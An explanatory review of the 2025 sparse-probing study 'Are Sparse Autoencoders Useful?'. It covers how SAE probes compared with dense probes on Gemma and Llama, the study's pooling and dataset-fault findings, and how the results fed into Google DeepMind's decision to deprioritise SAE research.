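# "Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?": The 2025 Sparse-Probing Study, DeepMind's Decision and the Debate

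## Sparse autoencoders, probes and how the study compared them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network used to break up a language model's internal state into parts that people can interpret. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) asked whether a classifier using those parts does better than an ordinary classifier using the raw internal state. It rarely does, even under conditions the researchers chose because they expected SAEs to have an advantage.

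### From activations to latents

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Google's Gemma-2-9B, the study's main model, has 42 layers and activations of about 3,500 numbers each. People learn very little from reading those numbers directly. Many researchers think a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations and seldom to a single number. On that view, an activation is roughly a sum of a few concept directions, each with its own strength, and the model can represent more concepts than it has dimensions by letting the directions overlap a little.

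An SAE tries to recover that sum. The study took its SAEs from a public collection that Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, trained on Google's Gemma 2 models. Each consists of an encoder and a decoder:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

The encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer list of numbers, $f(x)$, nearly all of which are zero. Each entry is a latent and has its own direction, a column of the matrix $W_{dec}$. The decoder multiplies each direction by the value of its latent and adds up the results to get $\hat{x}$, an approximation of $x$. The function $\sigma$ zeroes out most latents, and in Gemma Scope it keeps only those whose values exceed a threshold learned separately for each latent.

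Training needs no labels. It adjusts the matrices and thresholds to make this quantity small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|f(x)\|_0$$

The squared term is the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild. The other term counts the nonzero latents, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each one. Together, the two terms push the SAE to rebuild each activation from only a few directions. Researchers hope these are the directions the model itself uses for concepts, but the objective does not measure whether they are.

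An SAE's width is its number of latents, and its L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. One of the SAEs in the study has a width of about a million and an L0 of 193, so roughly one latent in 5,400 is active on a typical token. The lay summary of *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* suggests that a good SAE might return latents for animals, colours, movements and pangrams when given the sentence about the quick brown fox and the lazy dog.

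It is hard to tell whether an SAE is good, because nobody has a list of the concepts a language model really uses to compare its latents against. Researchers had mostly relied on proxies, above all how well an SAE reconstructs activations at a given L0. This is easy to measure and optimise, but it can mislead. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, that an SAE of unlimited width could in theory reconstruct perfectly with a single active latent per token. It would have a separate latent for every activation it might meet, and it would explain nothing. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) gives a less extreme example, from a toy model whose true features the researchers had set themselves. When they forced the L0 below the toy model's true value, a trained SAE that blended features together reconstructed activations better than an SAE they had built from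 the correct features.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) gets around the lack of ground truth by generating artificial activations from 16,384 known directions and checking how many of them an SAE recovers. The result is conclusive for the artificial data, but a real model may be organised differently. Kantamneni and colleagues instead tested SAEs on a downstream task, meaning one that people can state and score without mentioning interpretability. They reasoned that if SAEs really find the concepts inside a model, they should make some practical task easier, and they chose probing as that task.

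### Probes, and why an SAE might help them

A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input and predicts a label, such as whether a text mentions a basketball player. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers because a probe measures one place in the network without changing it. The usual kind is logistic regression, which multiplies each number in the activation vector by a weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability. Training finds weights that fit a set of labelled examples. A dense probe uses the whole raw vector, while an SAE probe uses only *k* chosen latents.

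Probes are also useful outside interpretability research. The model computes its activations anyway, so running a probe on them adds almost no computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google has since put such probes into the versions of Gemini that the public uses. A better way to train probes would be valuable regardless of one's opinion of SAEs.

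The study scored every probe by its AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. AUC does not depend on the cut-off between "yes" and "no", which makes it convenient for comparing methods across many datasets.

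On the face of it, an SAE should not help at all. It reconstructs activations imperfectly, so its latents carry less information than the raw vector, and keeping only *k* of them discards still more. In their first write-up of the work, a LessWrong post, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels reasoned that a dense linear probe should naively always be at least as good on data like its training data. The argument is a little loose because the encoder's thresholds are not linear, but with plenty of clean examples the dense probe is clearly the better bet.

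A representation with less information can be more useful if what remains is easier to use. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of the bytes in an image file. The printout contains more information, but people can recognise the lion only from the photograph. The study's hypothesis was that SAE latents might similarly make information easier for a probe to use. A dense probe on Gemma-2-9B has about 3,500 weights. With twenty labelled examples, countless settings of those weights separate the positives from the negatives perfectly, and most of them rely on accidents of the sample. A probe on sixteen latents has far fewer ways to fit such accidents, and if each latent represents a real concept, most of the rules it can learn are sensible. Machine-learning researchers call this built-in preference for some answers over others an inductive bias.

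The same reasoning extends to bad labels. Suppose the task is to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, some of the labels are wrong, and the SAE has a latent for grammaticality. Subhash and Josh argued that the probe would then have few other inputs it could use to fit the errors. One might also hope that a latent for the concept would still work on test data that differ systematically from the training data, even where a dense probe failed because it relied on a quirk of the training set. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind similarly expected that, with good enough SAEs, a sparse probe would be less prone than a dense one to pick up spurious correlations, which are patterns that predict the label in one dataset but have nothing to do with the concept.

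There was already some evidence for this. In 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic trained classifiers to recognise harmful prompts about biological weapons (*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*). On a test set of prompts in other languages and encodings, the classifier that used SAE latents reached an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for raw activations. But they studied only one topic, with SAEs they deliberately trained on extra biology text, and they presented the work as preliminary.

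### Building the two kinds of probe

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 datasets, each built around a yes-or-no question about a piece of text. Some questions are easy, such as whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room". Others are about which sport a named athlete plays. In one of the hard datasets, the probe must predict from a newspaper headline whether the story ran on the front page, which a human reader could often only guess. The texts run from 5 to 1,024 tokens. Researchers have also used the collection to benchmark SAEs themselves, and Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found the probing test based on it the most reliable of six measures of SAE quality.

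For each text, the researchers ran Gemma-2-9B and kept the activation vector of the last token, as most probing studies do. The model has processed the whole text by then, so the vector can reflect anything in it. They used layer 20 for every task, the layer where the baselines (the methods without an SAE) did best on average. Critics later objected to using the same layer for every task. The researchers repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B with a different family of SAEs.

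To build an SAE probe they passed the training activations through the encoder and looked for the latents that differ most between the two classes. Write $m_i^{+}$ for the average value of latent $i$ over the positive training examples and $m_i^{-}$ for its average over the negative ones. Every latent then gets a score:

$$s_i = \left|\,m_i^{+} - m_i^{-}\,\right|$$

The *k* latents with the highest scores become the inputs to a logistic regression. This selection rule is crude because it considers each latent alone and does not divide by how much the latent varies, so a latent with large values has an advantage over one that is weaker but more consistent. The regression can correct some of this through its L1 penalty, which grows with the absolute size of each weight and tends to push the weights of unhelpful latents to exactly zero. The researchers set *k* to 16 for probes that a person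 could easily inspect, and to 128 for performance.

The baselines were five standard methods on the raw activations:

- logistic regression with an L2 penalty, which charges for squared weights and so shrinks them without removing them
- PCA regression, which compresses the activations to their main directions of variation before fitting
- nearest neighbours, which labels a text by the training examples closest to it
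- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees
- a multilayer perceptron, which is a small neural network

Each method has settings to choose, such as the strength of a penalty or the number of neighbours. The researchers tried ten settings for each method and kept whichever scored best on validation data, which are examples held back from training. When they had more than 128 examples, they held back a fifth. Otherwise, they repeatedly trained on most of the examples and validated on the rest, changing which ones they held back each time. They did not use the test data, which averaged 1,945 examples per dataset, to choose settings.

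Under standard conditions, a probe had up to 1,024 training examples with balanced classes. The researchers also tested four harder conditions. They cut the training set to as few as 2 examples, varied the share of positives from 5% to 95%, and flipped up to half of the training labels at random. For eight of the datasets, they tested the probes on altered texts, for instance in another language or with cartoon characters in place of historical figures, which they call covariate shift.

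### The quiver of arrows

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether someone who already has the five baselines would get better results by adding SAE probes. This is a more practical test than counting the datasets on which the best SAE probe beats the best baseline. They call the collection of methods a quiver and each method an arrow. For every dataset, they pick the baseline with the highest validation AUC and record its test AUC. They then add the SAE probes, pick again by validation AUC, and record the test AUC of that choice. The gain or loss from adding SAE probes is the second test AUC minus the first.

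Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Method | Validation AUC | Test AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on raw activations | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Best of the other four baselines | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| SAE probe | 0.94 | 0.90 |

Without the SAE probe, a practitioner would pick logistic regression and get 0.92 on the test data. With the SAE probe available, the practitioner would pick it for its validation score of 0.94 but get only 0.90 on the test data, which is 0.02 lower. This can easily happen because the validation set is a fifth of 1,024 examples, or about 205, and a probe can get the best score on so few examples by luck. When a baseline still has the best validation score, the choice stays the same and the difference is zero.

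If the researchers had picked by test AUC instead, they would have stayed with logistic regression in the example, and the difference would have been zero. The difference could never have been negative on any dataset, because adding SAE probes to the candidates cannot lower the highest score. Even SAE probes no better than the baselines would have shown an average gain, because one of them would sometimes have scored highest by chance. That gain would have been useless in practice, since a real user has no test labels to choose by. In their forum post, Subhash and Josh deliberately favored the baselines instead, choosing the best one on the test data and comparing a single SAE against it.

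The quiver only works if the validation data resemble the test data. This fails when labels are flipped, because the validation labels are corrupted too, and under covariate shift, because the validation texts come from a different distribution from the test texts. So in those two conditions the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

Some details of the design favour SAE probes and others count against them. Kantamneni and colleagues chose *k* and which SAEs to use after looking at test scores across all the datasets, which they acknowledge as a slight leak of test data. Any effect would have favoured the SAE probes, but probably not by much, because they relied only on broad trends. Probes improved with a higher L0 and a larger *k*, while width hardly mattered. They therefore used the SAE with the highest L0 at each of three widths (about 16,000, 131,000 and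 a million).

Ties in validation score went to the SAE probe. This matters mostly when there are only a handful of training examples, because most methods then get a perfect validation score. In that case the quiver is close to a direct comparison of an SAE probe with a baseline, so the tie rule helps SAEs only if their probes are better.

On the other hand, the quiver included six SAE probes, one for each combination of three widths and two values of *k*. Each added probe is another chance for one to score well in validation by luck and then do worse on the test data, as in the invented example, and Kantamneni and colleagues concede that this may put SAE probes at a disadvantage. The SAE probes also used only logistic regression, while the probes on raw activations used five methods. To check whether the quiver itself caused the result, the researchers compared the best SAE probe directly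 with the baseline, and the SAE probes still did worse.

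## What the study found, and where early gains disappeared

Subhash and Josh first reported encouraging results for SAEs in a LessWrong post, which came out of a two-week research sprint in 2024 and was originally titled "SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!" They compared an SAE probe with the best of five baselines on over 60 datasets, using training sets of 2 to 1,024 examples. The SAE probe won 27% of these comparisons, and 35% of those with fewer than 34 examples. When they flipped 30% of the training labels, the SAE probe beat logistic regression on about 40% of the datasets, and with heavier label noise it won on more than 60%.

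In February 2025 the researchers added a notice to the post calling their results "substantially more negative" and withdrawing the claim that SAE probes were a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit. By then they were using 113 datasets, choosing between methods by validation score, and measuring the average change in AUC instead of counting wins.

The switch from counting wins matters because a method can win fairly often and still not be useful. In the post's own results with little data, SAE probes had both the largest wins and the largest losses, so someone could benefit from them only by knowing in advance which datasets suit them. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a later forum post, Subhash and Josh say they had been excited about wins on some very noisy datasets. When they used validation AUC to choose between the SAE probe and the baseline, they could not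 reliably pick the better one, so they concluded that the earlier wins were probably luck.

This does not fully explain what happened to the label-noise result, because both the post and the paper compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression there. But the post's probe used 100 latents from an SAE with a width of a million, while the paper's used 128 latents from one with a width of 16,000. The mix of datasets also changed. The post's clearest wins under label noise were on detecting whether a text contains a particular phrase. Such tasks make up 21 of the 113 datasets and were probably a larger share of the first 60 or so. The researchers did not test these changes separately, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

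### Results in each condition

| Condition | What varied | Comparison | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing (up to 1,024 balanced examples) | Quiver | Slight loss |
| Data scarcity | 20 training-set sizes, from 2 to 1,024 | Quiver | No meaningful gain at any size |
| Class imbalance | 19 shares of positives, from 5% to 95% | Quiver | No meaningful gain at any share |
| Label noise | 11 shares of flipped labels, from 0 to 50% | One SAE probe against logistic regression | No meaningful gain at any share |
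| Covariate shift | The test texts, for 8 datasets | One SAE probe against logistic regression | Often worse |

Under standard conditions, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes to the set of candidate methods slightly lowered the average test AUC. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected this because there were so many clean examples.

The results with scarce or unbalanced data are more damaging to the case for SAEs, because the researchers thought SAEs should help there. SAE probes were chosen from the quiver on up to 40 datasets in a given condition. With very small training sets, this was mostly because ties went to the SAE probe. With unbalanced classes, it tended to happen when one class was very rare. Choosing SAE probes did not improve results on the test data in either case.

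Noisy labels also make validation scores unreliable. The researchers assumed that a sensible practitioner would ignore those scores and use the method that had worked best in other settings, so they compared logistic regression with a single SAE probe on clean test data. The SAE probe still had the higher AUC on many datasets, but it performed poorly as the noise increased. At the highest noise level, half the labels were flipped at random, which left no information about the task for either method to learn.

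The test of covariate shift also compared sparse autoencoder probes directly with logistic regression, which usually did better. The researchers trained each probe on ordinary texts and tested it on 300 altered ones. Two of the eight altered test sets were existing, deliberately extreme versions of tasks on grammar and logical entailment. For three others, the researchers translated the texts of phrase-spotting tasks. The remaining three were about historical figures, and the researchers changed the spelling of the names or substituted cartoon characters.

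### The "living room" latent

Kantamneni and colleagues considered two explanations for why the SAE probes failed under covariate shift. The probes might have relied on latents that predicted the label in the training data only by coincidence, or on latents that were relevant but too narrow to work on the altered texts.

To test the first explanation, the researchers took three tasks on which the SAE probes had done badly and looked at the eight highest-scoring latents for each. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a short description of every latent, and OpenAI's o1 ranked the descriptions by relevance to the task. Removing the least relevant latents until only one remained raised the AUC on altered texts by 0.024 for the "living room" task and by 0.052 for the entailment task. On the third task, whether a historical figure was a politician, the researchers write that AUC "increases" by 0.077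 after pruning. They must have meant "decreases", because they conclude that the task needs all eight latents, and their appendix lists it as the case where pruning failed. The two gains were much smaller than the drop in performance from ordinary to altered texts, so coincidental latents were not the main problem.

The second explanation fits the "living room" task well. One latent, which Claude described as mentions of living rooms or parlours, detects the phrase almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of about 0.99, but its AUC is only 0.64 on French translations of the same texts. When the researchers had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages, the latent was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. It seems to represent the English phrase more than the idea of a living room. A latent that Claude described as laboratory equipment, and that o1 ranked last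 for relevance, did about as well on the French texts, with an AUC of 0.65, and the researchers did not find out why.

Subhash and Josh had already seen this problem in their first post, where a latent that detected "control group" perfectly in English did not activate on the Spanish, German and French equivalents. They blamed the SAEs' training data, which was mostly English. If they were right, the failure is partly specific to these SAEs, and better training data might fix it. The Anthropic SAE classifier described above did better than raw activations on prompts in other languages. But it detected a broad topic, and its SAEs had been trained on extra text about that topic, so the two results may not conflict. Still, a practitioner who trusted the description of the "living room" latent would have expected it to work in French.

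### A second model and newer SAEs

The results on Llama-3.1-8B were similar. Kantamneni and colleagues used layer 16 and a single SAE with a width of about 128,000 and an L0 of 55. Under standard conditions, the SAE probe did clearly better than the baselines on a few datasets, unlike with Gemma, but the overall difference was not statistically significant. SAE probes also didn't help with scarce data, unbalanced classes or noisy labels. The researchers left out covariate shift because it would have taken extra work. The replication is a little weaker than the main experiment because it tried only one SAE, and on Gemma a higher L0 had generally produced better probes.

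The researchers also tested whether newer SAE designs worked better for probing. They compared eight designs released between October 2023 and December 2024, all trained on the smaller Gemma-2-2B. For each design, they averaged the test AUC of 16-latent probes over all the datasets and kept the score at the best L0. Newer designs scored slightly higher, but the trend was not statistically significant and was much smaller than the variation between datasets. With only eight designs, the comparison could easily miss a modest improvement. Still, the newer designs were clearly better at reconstructing activations for a given L0, and little of that improvement carried over to probing. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Subhash and Josh take this as a sign that reconstruction error is a poor proxy for usefulness, and suggest training SAEs directly for downstream performance even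 if they reconstruct slightly worse.

Other researchers can now repeat the test on newer SAEs with the *SAE Probes Benchmark*, a software package built from the study's code. It runs the standard, scarcity and imbalance conditions on any SAE in a common format. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) uses the study's 113 tasks to evaluate a different way of learning dictionaries. To build its sparse probes, it divides each dictionary entry's values by their average size when active, then chooses the entries that best separate the classes. This scaling removes the advantage that the original selection rule gave to latents with large values.

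### Pooling over tokens

The negative results seemed to conflict with an October 2024 finding by Bricken and colleagues that SAE features were slightly better than raw activations. They had used max-pooling, which takes each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt rather than only its value at the last token. Max-pooling put the SAE classifier ahead on their synthetic prompts, but the raw activations of the last token did better on prompts written by people. Bricken and colleagues were not sure why, but they noted that max-pooling gives the classifier about a hundred times as many active features per prompt, so it may have fitted quirks of the synthetic training data.

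Max-pooling makes sense for latents because, if a latent stands for a concept, its maximum over a text shows whether the concept came up anywhere, even if the last token is unrelated to it. Bricken and colleagues also max-pooled the raw activations for their baseline, and Kantamneni and colleagues argue that this was unfair to the baseline. A single number in an activation vector usually has no meaning of its own. Taking the maximum of each number separately mixes values from different tokens, so the direction that represented a concept may be lost. The argument is plausible, but the appendix table they cite for it has no scores for max-pooled raw activations. The table does cover another method, which joins the 20 main PCA components of every token, and this was usually worse than using the last token alone.

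Kantamneni and colleagues therefore built a stronger baseline, an attention-pooled probe. Write $x_t$ for the activation vector of token $t$. The probe learns two vectors, $q$ and $v$, and computes

$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{\exp(x_t \cdot q)}{\sum_s \exp(x_s \cdot q)}$$

The vector $v$ scores each token, as the weights of an ordinary linear probe would. The vector $q$ determines how much each token counts, through weights $a_t$ that add up to one. If only one word in a long text matters, training can find a $q$ that puts nearly all the weight on that word. Because $q$ and $v$ are directions in the whole activation space, the probe does not depend on individual activation values being meaningful.

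The researchers compared these methods on a random sample of their datasets. SAE probes that used only the last token won on 2.2% of the sample. SAE probes that used max-pooled latents beat the last-token baseline on 19.6%. The SAE win rate fell to 8.7% when both the SAE probes and the baselines could use either pooling or the last token, and the baselines included the attention-pooled probe.

These percentages come from a small number of datasets. Kantamneni and colleagues write that the sample had 60, but none of the three percentages is a whole number of wins out of 60, and the table in their appendix lists only 46 datasets. The percentages correspond exactly to 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. The stronger baseline therefore reduced the wins from 9 to 4, and a different sample could easily have given somewhat different percentages.

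The AUCs for individual datasets make the pattern easier to see. These four examples use the SAE with the higher L0 of the two in the comparison:

| Task | Dense, last token | SAE, last token | SAE, max-pooled | Dense, attention-pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this place in Manhattan? | 0.780 | 0.745 | 0.805 | 0.872 |
| Is this text hate speech? | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.788 | 0.812 |
| Is this tweet happy? | 0.787 | 0.759 | 0.853 | 0.851 |
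| Is this answer about everyday physics right? | 0.885 | 0.854 | 0.790 | 0.903 |

In the first two rows, the max-pooled SAE probe no longer looks like a clear improvement when the dense probe can also use the whole text. On happy tweets, the two pooled probes are nearly equal. On everyday physics, max-pooling makes the SAE probe considerably worse.

The comparison is slightly uneven because Kantamneni and colleagues tried attention pooling only on raw activations, although Bricken and colleagues had suggested it might help both features and raw activations. An attention-pooled SAE probe might have recovered some of the lost advantage. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) is uneven in the same way, since it uses learned attention for raw activations but a fixed rule for combining SAE latents.

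The experiment also does not fully explain Anthropic's result. Kantamneni and colleagues did not have Anthropic's data, and they point out that it may be one of the few datasets on which SAE probes win. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a 2026 survey, treats the fall in the win rate as direct evidence that the choice of baseline matters in the Kantamneni study. But it warns against attributing every disagreement between studies to pooling, since the studies also differ in features, classifiers and baselines.

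The attention-pooled probe proved useful in its own right. Kramár and colleagues, who credit the study with introducing it, used a version of it in their work on Gemini. They built on Shabalin and Belrose's extension, which has several sets of $q$ and $v$, and added a small neural network that processes the activations first.

### Finding faults in datasets

SAE probes might also be worth using because people can inspect them, even if they classify no better. In an earlier example from Bricken and colleagues, an SAE classifier counted a latent for academic formatting instructions, such as a word limit or a request for italics, as evidence that a prompt was harmless. This was true of their synthetic data but not in general. When they added such instructions to 300 harmful prompts, both the SAE classifier and the one on raw activations classified almost all of them as harmless. Phrases they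 had found by inspecting the raw activations, mostly polite thanks, were much less effective.

Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT. One latent separated the two with an AUC of 0.82, but it was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space, so a probe on the last token could do well without learning anything about writing style.

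The researchers at first thought that only an SAE probe could have revealed this, but a dense logistic regression probe revealed it too. Neel Nanda, the study's senior author, suggested running the dense probe over text from the Pile, a large public collection, to see which tokens scored highest. They tried it on 2.8 million tokens, and the highest-scoring ones were mostly punctuation, which showed that the probe had picked up the same cue.

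Subhash and Josh still thought the SAE was more convenient, since public websites already show which texts activate each latent. They also doubted that Nanda's check would work if the misleading cue were only the second or third most important thing a probe had learned, though they did not test this. A dense probe mixes all its cues into a single direction, while an SAE probe lists them separately.

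The automatic descriptions of latents were not always reliable, however. The description of the punctuation latent was "statistical or numerical data and measurements". Another latent identified texts about Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its description was about researchers and scientific authors. A third classified news topics almost perfectly on three datasets, apparently by text length, though its description was about mathematical and programming notation.

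The other case was CoLA, a dataset of sentences that linguists have labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent from the million-wide SAE seemed to be active on ungrammatical sentences, with an AUC of 0.76. Where it disagreed with the labels, the labels often seemed to be wrong. "An example of these substances be tobacco", for example, was labelled grammatical. But the dense logistic regression probe also flagged that sentence, along with other ungrammatical ones such as "Susan hopes herself to sleep", so it was again enough to reveal the problem.

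To estimate how many labels were wrong, the researchers asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences and took the majority vote. It differed from the labels on about 25% of the sentences, compared with 13% when the creators of CoLA checked their labels against human judgments. The 25% figure is uncertain because, as Subhash and Josh found in the first post, the models' answers depended heavily on the prompt, and the prompt they chose also required correct punctuation. The latent was also fallible, since one of the five sentences labeled grammatical that activated it most was "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did", which is unusual but correct English.

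One result from CoLA still favoured SAEs. The researchers trained classifiers on the original labels and tested them against the language models' verdicts. Logistic regression, a 128-latent SAE probe and the single latent were about equally accurate overall. On the sentences where the language models disagreed with the original labels, the single latent did best, followed by the SAE probe, with logistic regression well behind. Subhash and Josh had predicted this for noisy labels, because a classifier with only one input has little room to learn individual errors.

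This advantage is smaller than it looks, though, because a classifier can be right on those sentences only by contradicting the original labels. One that has learned the labels less well will therefore tend to score higher. If the single latent was no more accurate overall, it must have done worse on the sentences where the models agreed with the original labels. It may help find suspect labels, but it was not better at identifying grammatical sentences.

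## How the study entered Google DeepMind's decision

In March 2025, about a month after the study came out, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published the forum post *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. In it, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues announced that they were deprioritising fundamental SAE research, meaning work to understand and improve SAEs, "for the moment". They cited the study by Kantamneni and colleagues as one of their reasons, alongside their own experiment. They still planned to use SAEs as one tool among several, and they did not think everyone else should stop working on them. But they suspected that the field had invested too much in the method.

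People paid attention to the announcement partly because the DeepMind team had done so much to promote SAEs. It had spent much of 2024 on them and trained the Gemma Scope SAEs that the study tested. Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan co-wrote both the study and the announcement, so the announcement is not an independent verdict. The team's experiment adds new evidence because it used different data, but some of the same people decided what would count as a fair test.

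### Detecting harmful intent

Like Kantamneni and colleagues, Smith's team wanted to test SAEs on a practical task. The team would have been encouraged even by an SAE probe that did not beat the baseline, if it came close and worked in a noticeably different way.

The team chose to detect when a user asks a model for help with something harmful. A prompt still counted as harmful if it contained a jailbreak (text meant to get around a model's safety training), even when the jailbreak worked. They again used activations from layer 20, taken from Gemma 2 9B IT, the chat version of the study's main model.

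The training data combined harmful requests from one public dataset with ordinary instructions from another. To make the task harder, the team added jailbreaks to some of the harmful requests and turned some into harmless prompts that still looked harmful, for instance by asking only for the text's word count. The out-of-distribution set came from other datasets and used jailbreaks and harmless rewrites that the probes had not seen in training. There were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples.

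The dense probe scored an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, where the team had thought sparse SAE probes might do better. Probes on a single latent could not fit the training data. Probes on about 20 latents could, and they did almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind, but they were clearly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. The results were similar whether the team chose latents by the gap between class averages, as Kantamneni and colleagues had, or with an L1 penalty.

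The dense probe scored 0.999, so no SAE probe could have beaten it by a meaningful margin, and the experiment could show only that SAEs were about as good or worse. The result is still informative because the dense probe did not fail on unfamiliar data, where the case for SAEs had assumed it might, and the sparse probes did worse.

The team suspected that part of the problem was its SAEs for the chat model, which it had trained on ordinary text formatted as user prompts and never on the model's own conversations. It trained new SAEs from scratch on chat data, and separately gave the existing ones further training on it. Both approaches helped by a similar amount, but the further training, which the team used for its main results, closed only about half the gap to the dense probe. Resetting some of the latents before the further training, or adding the harmful-intent prompts to the SAEs' training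 data, made no clear difference. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up may have been too noisy to detect small improvements.

The team also trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation instead of on the activation itself. With the original SAEs, this lowered the score by 0.0018 on test data like the training data and by 0.048 out of distribution. With the SAEs that had further training on chat data, the drops were 0.0024 and 0.039. A probe on the reconstruction can use information from every latent, so a limit on the number of latents cannot explain the drops. The SAEs had discarded some information that mattered mostly on unfamiliar prompts.

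Smith and colleagues offer several explanations for the sparse probes' failure and guess that more than one is right. Harmful intent may not be made up of a few simple concepts, in which case a sparse probe would perform poorly even with a perfect SAE. The SAEs may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them, which better training might fix. Or they may represent misleading patterns just as cleanly as meaningful ones, so that a sparse probe is no more likely to rely on the meaningful ones. The team had also become unsure whether even an ideal SAE should beat a dense probe on unfamiliar data.

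SAEs did help the team find a problem with its data. When the team looked at which latents best separated harmful from harmless prompts in an early version of the data, one of the best seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by checking for them. The team also found other formatting differences, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and removed them before the main experiment. This made the comparison somewhat unfair to SAEs, because the dense probe might otherwise have learned the same shortcuts and done worse out of distribution.

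Smith and colleagues gave SAEs less credit for finding flaws in their data because the study by Kantamneni and colleagues had shown that an ordinary dense probe could reveal such flaws too. Smith's team thought the same method would probably have worked on their data, but they were not entirely consistent. In one place they say they could plausibly have found the problems without SAEs given more time, and in another that it is unclear whether they would ever have noticed the question marks using linear probes alone. The study therefore added to the negative results on probing and also made the team's one positive result for SAEs look less impressive.

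### Why the team changed course

Smith and colleagues call their probing results disheartening but "not enough to pivot on their own". They put more weight on the number of separate attempts that had gone badly:

- Kantamneni and colleagues had found that SAE probes rarely helped.
- Farrell and colleagues had reported poor results when they used SAEs for unlearning, which means making a model lose chosen knowledge.
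- Wu and colleagues had found that simple baselines were better than SAEs at steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations. A later paper, *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines*, disputes this.
- Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, had found that linear probes detected deceptive behaviour better than SAE probes.
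- SAEs had known faults, such as latents whose weak activations made no sense, latents that missed examples of their own concept, and specific latents that took over some of the cases a more general latent should have covered.
- The few clear successes against good baselines mostly involved simple concepts, such as whether a text is a regular expression (a pattern used to search text).

The team argues that if SAEs were a big step forward for interpretability, finding convincing uses for them should not have been so hard. This is reasonable, but its strength depends on whether researchers had tried the right tasks, and the team admits that nobody yet knew which tasks suit SAEs. Three of the negative results, from the team, the study and Apollo, concern probing. If probing is a poor use of SAEs, those results should count for less than three separate failures. The results on unlearning and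 steering do not have this problem.

The team also listed some promising signs, including the use of SAEs to audit models and to suggest hypotheses about text datasets. In an exchange with Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who doubted that sparse probing was a good test of SAEs, Nanda said all the evidence together had changed his mind. He added that team members disagreed about how much the harmful-intent result should count.

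The announcement makes the study's results sound slightly better for SAEs than they were. Smith and colleagues write that sparse probing had an advantage only when the labels were highly corrupted, or potentially when there was little data. This matches Subhash and Josh's original 2024 post better than the paper, which found no meaningful gain in either condition. Because the error favours SAEs, it cannot have contributed to the team's decision to deprioritise them.

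The team did not think the remaining problems were hopeless. It wanted future SAE research to focus less on improving reconstruction at a given sparsity and more on why SAEs fall short on practical tasks. It found Matryoshka SAEs encouraging because they made a fairly small change to the training objective that seemed to make specific latents less likely to take over from general ones. The team itself planned to compare different versions of a model, study models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpret models that reason at length before answering.

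### Pragmatic interpretability

By December 2025 the team had turned these lessons into a broader research strategy. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* said that the team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. The team would instead work on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure its progress on "proxy tasks", which stand in for a longer-term goal and can be tested on today's models. Josh Engels, who had worked on the probing study, was a co-author, as were Nanda and Rajamanoharan.

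The DeepMind team's main cautionary example is its own work on SAEs. It thinks it made significant tactical errors in 2024 by judging them on how well they reconstructed activations at a given sparsity, a measure it could improve without knowing what the improvement was good for. The team says it learned far more from practical tasks. These included tests of whether sparse SAE probes would do better out of distribution, a prediction that turned out to be mostly false. The team doubts it could have confidently decided to deprioritise SAEs without such tests.

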